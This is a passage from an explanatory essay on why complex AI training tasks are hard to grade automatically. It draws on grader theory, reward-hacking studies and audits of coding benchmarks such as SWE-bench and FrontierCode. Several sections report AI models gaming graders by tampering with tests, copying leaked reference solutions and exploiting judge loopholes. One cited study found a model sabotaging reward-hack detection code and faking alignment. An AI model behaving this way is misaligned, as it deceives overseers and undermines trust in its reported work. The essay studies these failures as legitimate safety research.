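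The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so the researchers compared each task's success rate with the rate they would expect from its length. Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower on average. Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

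Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the cleaner ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. However, all the tasks were scored automatically, and even the messiest had only half of the messiness factors, so the result is weak evidence about work as messy as writing a research paper.

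The score also mixes complexity with difficulty and grading. A changing environment makes a task more complex, but an opponent who exploits the agent's mistakes mainly makes it harder, and "not purely automatic scoring" describes the grader. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, and they warn that this probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. The 8 points are therefore a rough estimate for one set of tasks and models, not a measure of the effect of complexity in general.

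One of their experiments shows how hard such effects are to predict. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of research documents, and the question named the "AR report" as the source. The researchers made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the document more often.

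## Why complex tasks are hard to grade automatically

Calendar Gym shows that a builder can make a task more complex without making it harder to check. The argument that complexity and verifiability conflict anyway has four steps:

1. Valuable work has many acceptable outcomes, and some of its requirements are unstated.
2. The builder has to fix the grader before seeing the attempts.
3. The grader therefore checks only part of what matters.
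4. Training reinforces whatever passes, so the model learns to satisfy the checks at the expense of everything else.

Each step in this argument is partly right but has exceptions. If every step always held, more complexity would always mean a worse grader, and training on complex tasks would reliably teach the wrong thing.

### Unstated requirements

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying a reward to writing a contract. Even a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has unstated terms. Neither side expects delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms walks around the vase, because the law, the mover's reputation and ordinary manners supply what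 the contract omits.

Economists have several explanations for why contracts stay incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels for most of them in the design of rewards. A grader for the office move could have the same gaps:

| Why a contract omits something | A similar gap in the grader |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | No check that the lift can carry the safe |
| Writing it down costs too much | Rules for desks and doors, but none for 40 people's preferences |
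| Nobody could verify it | No check that the staff feel consulted |
| The parties plan to revise it | A first version that the builder will correct after seeing attempts |
| A third party will fill the gap | A judge model that decides cases the rules don't cover |

The builder can often write the missing requirements down. For example, adding the word "edit" to the Calendar Gym instruction makes it match the check. Many acceptable outcomes are not a serious obstacle, since a program can check each plan against rules.

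Some requirements depend on circumstances, so no fixed wording captures them. A robot carrying boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path, but breaking it may be right if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. If the vase is sacred to those patients, the robot should avoid breaking it after all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's norms into an AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and conclude that an AI needs a way to consult those norms when a new case arises. A grader needs this too, which is much of the appeal of judge models. Unstated requirements are therefore a serious problem mainly when circumstances vary too widely for whoever wants the work to list what they want.

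### Fixing the grader in advance

A manager who inspects a finished office can object to a blocked fire exit without having listed clear fire exits as a requirement beforehand, but nobody can inspect every attempt in a training run this way.

Builders can still revise a grader between runs, or even during one. One founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against cheating takes "many many iterations". In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that rewards repeatedly collapsed while they trained agents on office tasks, partly because a judge model penalized invalid tool calls too lightly. They tightened the checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with zero reward if it contained a malformed call. Training then stayed stable from update 170 to 270. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) studies repairs to environments during training and measures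 how often the resulting models exploit loopholes they have not seen before.

The grader therefore only has to exist before the attempts it grades. This constraint is weaker than the one originally claimed, but it still matters because somebody has to notice a fault in the grader before repairing it, and by then the training software may have updated the model many times on bad grades. A judge model can react to something its builder didn't foresee, but the builder still has to write its instructions in advance, and the judge makes its own mistakes.

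### How small gaps add up

Suppose a task has n requirements, and the builder's checks capture each of them with probability c. If the gaps are independent, meaning that missing one requirement makes missing another neither more nor less likely, then:

probability of capturing every requirement = c^n

| Number of requirements | c = 0.98 | c = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
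| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

A builder with a 98% chance of capturing each requirement will produce a complete grader about 90% of the time for a task with 5 requirements, but only about a third of the time for a task with 50. To reach 90% on the larger task, the builder can miss only about one requirement in 500.

In real graders, gaps cluster. A builder who forgets about security, for example, will probably miss all the security requirements. Complete graders are therefore more common than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where a builder captures either every requirement or none, the probability of a complete grader is 98% however many requirements there are. But clustering does not change the average number of missed requirements, which is n × (1 − c). With 50 requirements and c = 0.98, that average is one per task.

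A gap in the checks does little harm if attempts that pass nearly always meet the unchecked requirements too. Someone who properly repairs the leap-day crash has probably not broken the time-zone code, even if no test covers it. How often this holds is an empirical question, and software maintainers have rejected many AI-written patches that passed the tests. Graders for complex work are almost always incomplete, but the harm to training depends on how much bad work they let through.

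### False passes on hard tasks

Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, f the false-pass rate and m the false-fail rate. Then:

share of rewarded attempts that are bad = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

For a grader that wrongly passes 5% of bad attempts and never fails a good one, 1,000 attempts would on average give:

| True success rate | Good attempts rewarded | Bad attempts rewarded | Bad share of rewards |
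|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 25% | 250 | 37.5 | 13% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but the share of rewards that go to bad work rises because fewer attempts succeed. When the true success rate is about the same as the false-pass rate, roughly half the rewards go to bad work. If the model never succeeds, the grader still passes 5% of attempts, and all of those rewards are mistaken.

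Comparing attempts within a group makes this worse, because a pass gets a larger advantage when few others in its group pass. A false pass on a hard task is more likely to be the only pass in its group, so it tends to change the model more.

These effects come from difficulty, so they also apply to simple tasks that the model rarely solves. Complexity adds to the problem by making gaps, and therefore false passes, more likely. The table assumes the false-pass rate stays at 5%, but the rate rises during training if the model learns which kinds of bad work pass.

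Zhang and colleagues observed a real example while training agents to add features to software. In one early run, agents found copies of the reference solution that remained in the environment. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward and were therefore reinforced by training. Tasks of this type were hard, and a model failed all eight attempts on 83% of those the researchers screened. The researchers removed the copies they had identified and protected the test files.

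### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists studied rewards that cover only part of a job long before anyone trained AI agents with them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could reward results. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, so a bonus for one task can draw attention away from another.

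Their most striking result concerns a contractor remodelling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any. The contractor doesn't mind a certain amount of work, and for a fixed fee will divide that effort however the homeowner asks. With even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

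This extreme result assumes that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the expression is 0, so there should be no bonus. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative. With the same B₁ and B₂ and a ratio of −0.5, the expression is 2, and a bonus is more worthwhile than if the tasks were unrelated.

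The second case is a good reason to doubt that partial rewards always do harm. Correctly diagnosing the leap-day crash helps an agent pass the tests and makes a clean repair more likely, so rewarding passed tests can improve both. The harm arises when the agent has an easier way to pass.

A trainer cannot copy the fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from equal rewards. The trainer can instead give the measurable result less weight or leave it out, which are the closest equivalents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that either can be right. A self-driving car, for example, may need weaker rewards for speed because rewards for considerate driving are much less reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. This is harder with a single model, because training it on one kind of task changes the weights it uses for the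 other.

### A theorem about partial grading

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model will divide its effort differently from the ideal, generally putting too little into the unmeasured dimensions.

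In their model, w is how much a dimension matters to the user and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the user's real goals. The model then acts as if the dimensions had these weights:

measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

The theorem establishes that some loss occurs, but the loss can be small, depending on λ. Suppose there are two dimensions, one measured and one not, with w = 1 for both and r = 1 for the measured one, and that quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is highest when effort is split evenly. With λ = 0.5, the model puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension, and total quality is 5% below the ideal. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99% of its effort there, and total quality is 23% below the ideal.

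Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 5 tools give 15 dimensions and 32 tools give 528. A builder who writes three checks per tool covers all 15 dimensions with 5 tools, but only 96 of the 528, or 18%, with 32 tools.

A check on the end result could cover many of these interactions at once. Wang and Huang argue that a single score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the grader. This is wrong even in their own model, which defines what the user wants as a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. A grader that computed this number would cause no distortion. A proof checker gives only a yes or a no, but its answer depends on every step of the proof.

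### Does training find the gaps?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In a well-known early case, OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and the AI learned to circle a group of targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes Anthropic's test of what happens when a language model learns to cheat graders in realistic training. The researchers took a pretrained model, trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat, and then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting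 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned in half of the responses.

Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Preventing the reward hacking reduced this misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training. The researchers also tested "inoculation prompting", which leaves the grader unchanged but adds a line to the training instructions saying that exploiting it is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Inoculation prompting changes what else the model learns from cheating, but doesn't make the model any better at the task.

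Reward hacking does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a diverse set of exploitable tasks using only reinforcement learning, and report reward hacking without egregious misalignment. Anthropic's study is also weak evidence that models find loopholes unaided during training, because its model had already seen documents describing them.

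For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable grader. The problem descriptions included hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but the models learned to hack the graders very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the tests had missed.

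The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, also found that models differ in how readily they learn to cheat. They gave eight models arithmetic puzzles in which a model could earn the reward either by finding the answer or by tampering with the problem or its test. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then had the other models imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had followed the common practice of keeping only solutions that pass the tests, which does not remove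 solutions that cheat the tests, and around 1.2% of the solutions they kept cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of the models trained this way cheated in over 96% of its final attempts, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated at all.

### Which loopholes a model exploits

These mixed results make sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model actually tries. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They trained a small model on mathematics questions with judge models as graders, and studied 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they computed its "exposure", the number of rewards it should earn per update at the start of training:

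exposure = answers per update × share of answers of this kind × false-pass rate for this kind

Exposure is the expected number of wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepts per update. With 256 answers per update, if 1% were of one kind and the judge accepted three-quarters of those, the exposure would be 256 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.92. No kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the main runs. In the 12 runs where the model exploited the judge, the first kind it exploited always had the highest exposure. That kind had the highest false-pass rate in only 6 of those runs, so a builder who tests only the grader will often focus on the wrong loophole.

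Without intervention, the model almost never gave such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 kinds, so the total exposure was below 0.03 even with a judge that accepts them all. Lyu and colleagues had to add empty answers to the model's earlier training to make exploitation happen within 300 updates. They tested only one small model and loopholes that were already known, so a larger model working on longer tasks might well find others.

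The experiment also confirms that difficulty matters. It included 12 pairs of runs, each with one run on hard questions and one on easy questions. In 7 pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard questions, and it never did so only on the easy ones. An accepted empty answer had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard questions as on easy ones, because fewer other answers in its group passed.

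Closing one loophole only delayed the exploitation. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the kind of answer the model had exploited first. The model exploited another kind instead, starting 10 updates later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

A later EleutherAI model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, fits the same explanation. EleutherAI made it by training a Qwen model on documents about the weaknesses of EleutherAI's graders. When asked to cheat, it succeeded on 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen model. Within tens of updates, reinforcement learning then led it to exploit the graders almost every time, but only on task sets with many of the exploits it already tended to use.

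*SimHack* (2026) also reports that the same starting model can hack at very different rates under different training recipes, and that choosing a lower-risk order of tasks delays hacking. Larger models may also be more likely to exploit graders. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hack rate of 8% after training, while models with 7 to 8 billion reached 45% to 50%. However, one of the two models that learned to cheat unaided in Countdown-Code had only 3 billion parameters, so size is not the whole explanation.

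*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a variant trained by reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites these figures, treats them as suggestive evidence about one family of models.

Developers might instead train models not to exploit loopholes, which would lower λ in Wang and Huang's terms. Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the year before their interviews, though it was still the interviewees' top concern. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers tried this by giving a model "character training", meant to instil good values, before training it on exploitable coding tasks, but the model still learned to hack.

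Training amplifies only the loopholes that the model already uses often enough for the grader to reward them repeatedly. Builders can look for these before a run starts, but complex tasks make this harder because they give an agent more things to try and their graders usually have more gaps.

### Theorem or tendency?

Complexity and verifiability tend to conflict, but not always. Wang and Huang's theorem applies only if the evaluation misses something, and they acknowledge that formal verification can cover everything. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample. It was enormous, and any other valid proof would have been just as acceptable, yet a program could check the exported version in minutes. Once experts had agreed on the formal statement, the task had no unstated requirements, changing circumstances or delayed effects. If the task had been to write a proof that mathematicians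 could learn from, the same checker would have covered only part of it.

Other complex work has similarly clear outcomes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that search for better programs or algorithms and use a test or an algebraic check to decide which ones to keep. The search can be long and its results unexpected, but the criterion for success stays fixed.

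Scientific research more broadly is harder to check. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run a research cycle without human help, using each result to choose the next step. Only one had outside validation of its results within the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents. An agent can run an experiment correctly and still compare its method with a weak alternative, or report the best of many attempts as if it were the only one. A program can confirm that the code ran, but that doesn't show the conclusion is true.

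A program can grade a long task with many acceptable outcomes if somebody can define success exactly. Automatic grading is much harder when requirements are unstated or important effects come later. Many jobs have some requirements that are easy to check and others that are not. For example, a program can check whether a new software feature works on chosen inputs, but it can't as easily check whether the next engineer will be able to maintain the feature.

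## What passing the tests leaves out: evidence from software

Programs can grade software better than other complex work, because they can run it and check what it does. Experts also review submitted code as part of their job, so researchers can compare a grader's verdicts with theirs. If tests miss a lot in software, graders for office work or research probably miss more.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

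SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks from 2023, draws on the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can report a problem with such a project (an "issue") or propose a change to its code (a "pull request"), and the project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. Each task pairs an issue with a pull request that resolved it. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.

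The grader runs the same two sets of hidden tests as for the leap-day bug: "fail-to-pass" tests for the fix itself, and "pass-to-pass" tests for what already worked. The fail-to-pass tests come from the original pull request, so their author wrote them to check one particular fix. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so the pass-to-pass tests can miss it when an agent breaks a distant part of the project.

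SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 original tasks and kept 500. Reviewers estimated that 91% of the 500 tasks would each take an engineer who knew the code less than an hour. Most of the tasks are small, clearly described bug fixes, so they should be easier to grade than most software work.

### Changes that pass the tests but aren't ready to merge

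METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared test results with a full review of the code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects. Each issue had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online, then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

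The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

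Changes that passed the tests were much more likely to work than the others, but about as likely to have poor documentation or formatting. Only four changes passed, so each one shifts their percentages by 25 points, and the table supports only this rough comparison.

The passing changes were still useful. METR's staff estimated that each needed about 26 minutes of repairs, a third of the time the original developers spent on an average task. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and a small internal tool might not need the missing documentation.

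In METR's larger study, from March 2026, four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The AI-written changes came from five models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest were close: maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats the 68% as the best score that anyone could expect from these reviewers, and adjusts the models' results accordingly:

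adjusted merge rate = share of attempts that maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge, or 34% after the adjustment.

The adjustment depends on a sample of only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 81%. A gap remains across that range, but its size varies from roughly 16 to 30 points.

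Reviewers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, which also matters for anyone hoping to automate maintainers' judgement. Some of the disagreement may come from changing standards, and some comes from taste. A grader that perfectly reproduced one maintainer's verdicts would still disagree with another maintainer fairly often.

### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed to resolve the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example because they ignored the project's conventions. Tests are meant to catch all of these problems except poor code quality. Maintainers also found bugs, which shows that the tests were incomplete even as tests of behaviour.

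The reasons for failure varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't do what they were supposed to. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on the merge rate, but many more of its failures were only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Test scores alone would not show most of these differences.

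A model trained on these tests would receive full reward for every passing change, including the roughly 60% that the maintainers turned down.

These results do not show that the models were unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise after feedback, whereas human developers usually go through several rounds of review before a maintainer accepts their change. METR acknowledges this and expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. However, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. All four passing changes in the earlier study had this fault.

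The models are also old by now. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but only 4.1 points more slowly (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best of their time. The second estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the gap was growing, let alone how large it is for the models of late 2026.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions, which was one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had cleaned up. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

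In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that weren't specified in the issue. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error.

In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the instruction didn't describe. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems in one function, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

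These 82 tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the web framework Django.

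OpenAI's other reason was that the projects are public and models were trained on them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, in one case from little more than the task's identifier. Strict tests make this problem worse because they can reject correct solutions that differ from the original fix, which favors models that have memorized it.

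Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark much more favourably. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed. The five best systems on the public leaderboard had all failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and found that 14 were invalid, a rate of 35%. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the systems solved raises the estimate to 10%.

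OpenAI's figure of 16% is higher even though OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. The estimates differ partly because a model can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the name the test requires, and estimates that start from tasks no system has solved will miss these cases. Both teams also had to decide how much an engineer should reasonably infer, and Brand and Denain say that a looser standard would lower their estimate to about 5%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

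In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed failing changes for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. This conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems to, because a test that would reject some correct solutions may not have rejected any if the agents' attempts were all wrong.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks are longer and more realistic. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated them under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

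Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and requirements that appeared only in the tests. Some instructions were misleading. The audit also found tests that covered too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers called this lack of coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents called it the main problem in 4.1%.

Only 70% of the tasks were sound, so the best model's score of 80.3% means that it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests account for some of these passes. The rest presumably came from guessing what the tests checked for or from having seen the original code, although OpenAI had found less evidence of memorised solutions in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

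The more complex benchmark has a higher share of broken tasks, which is weak evidence that complexity makes grading harder. It is weak because OpenAI screened all of SWE-Bench Pro but only the often-failed part of SWE-bench Verified, and engineers had already removed many bad tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The tests were both too strict and too lenient. They were written for one developer's solution, so they enforced some of its accidental details and didn't cover qualities that the maintainers checked by reading the code.

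### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, tried to reduce both errors with a benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The current version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), dates from October 2026 and largely keeps the grading method that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described in June.

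The maintainer breaks the decision to merge into separate criteria and chooses a check for each:

| What the maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests, which a language model can first adapt to the agent's code |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
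| Does the change stay within its scope? | Limits which files and how many lines the agent may change |
| Is the code readable and consistent with the rest? | Has a judge model compare it with written criteria |

Adapting the tests addresses the pylint problem. If the agent chose a different name for `get_annotation`, a language model changes the name in the tests to match and runs them as usual. This keeps most of the reliability of ordinary tests, although a careless adaptation could hide a real mistake.

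Running the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail, is simpler. For the leap-day bug, a test that checks only 1 March would pass on the old code, so it would not count. A test that always fails would satisfy this check, so the grader also needs to run the agent's tests on the repaired code, where they should pass.

Some criteria are "blockers", meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them, and such a change scores 0. A change that passes all the blockers receives a weighted share of the points for the criteria it meets. A model that averages 45% has therefore passed all the blockers in at least 45% of its attempts, and probably more.

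One of the June tasks shows what this method can catch. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The output on the screen is the same, so a test of it would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, though another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a tidier version later.

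FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough agent fixes both. Like the name `get_annotation`, the second fix is an unstated requirement, but a competent engineer could discover the bug by reading the code, whereas nobody could discover which name a developer would later choose. OpenAI used much the same distinction in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The distinction gives builders a usable rule for hidden requirements, but they still have to judge what an agent can fairly infer.

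### How far to trust the new grader

FrontierCode tests each grader by trying to break it. The task's writer tries to get deliberately wrong or incomplete work past the checks, and Devin looks for further exploits. The writer also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Four more solutions, aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%, show whether the grader can separate good work from mediocre work. Other engineers then review the task and often send it back.

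This scrutiny also revealed faults in the human-written code. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. One automated audit found a security hole in merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. A builder who copies a merged change and its tests directly into a training task will sometimes copy such faults too.

The evidence that the grading is accurate comes mostly from Cognition. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement but describe it inconsistently, in one place as a lower false-pass rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also makes either claim hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI labels the previous version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. A blind comparison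 with maintainers who had not written the criteria, like METR's, would be more convincing.

Cognition also competes on its own benchmark, with a coding model described in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). There is no obvious sign of favouritism in the scores:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
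| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Models that looked similar on version 1.1 are far apart on version 2.0, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

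These numbers don't estimate how often AI can produce mergeable code in normal use, because the tasks are deliberately hard and agents again work without a reviewer's comments. Models can learn to write mergeable code through current training methods. In June, the best model scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks, and by October the best score on a revised version of that set was 54.6%.

For training, the main obstacle is the maintainers' time. At 40 hours a task, the 3,200 tasks in the WEAVE training run would have taken 128,000 hours to write, or about 64 years of one person's full-time work. The tests that projects already have take far less time to use, which is a strong reason to train on them despite their gaps.

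## Why training sets fill up with simple tasks

FrontierCode's maintainers spend over 40 hours on a task because they have to work out in advance how to grade everything they care about. In far less time, a programmer can write a generator that produces unlimited sorting puzzles. This difference in time is the most obvious reason why training sets fill up with simple tasks, but the way laboratories buy and filter tasks also contributes.

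A training set full of tasks that are trivial to check can still challenge a model, because such tasks can be hard to do. For example, a program can create an integration problem by picking a function, differentiating it, and asking the model to recover the original. However hard the integral is, the program can check the model's answer by differentiating it. A condolence note to a client, by contrast, takes a few minutes to write, but no program can confirm that the tone is right.

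### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain collected these prices for Epoch AI in early 2026:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. At $2,000 a task, a builder who spent as long on each task as FrontierCode's maintainers did would earn $50 an hour before expenses.

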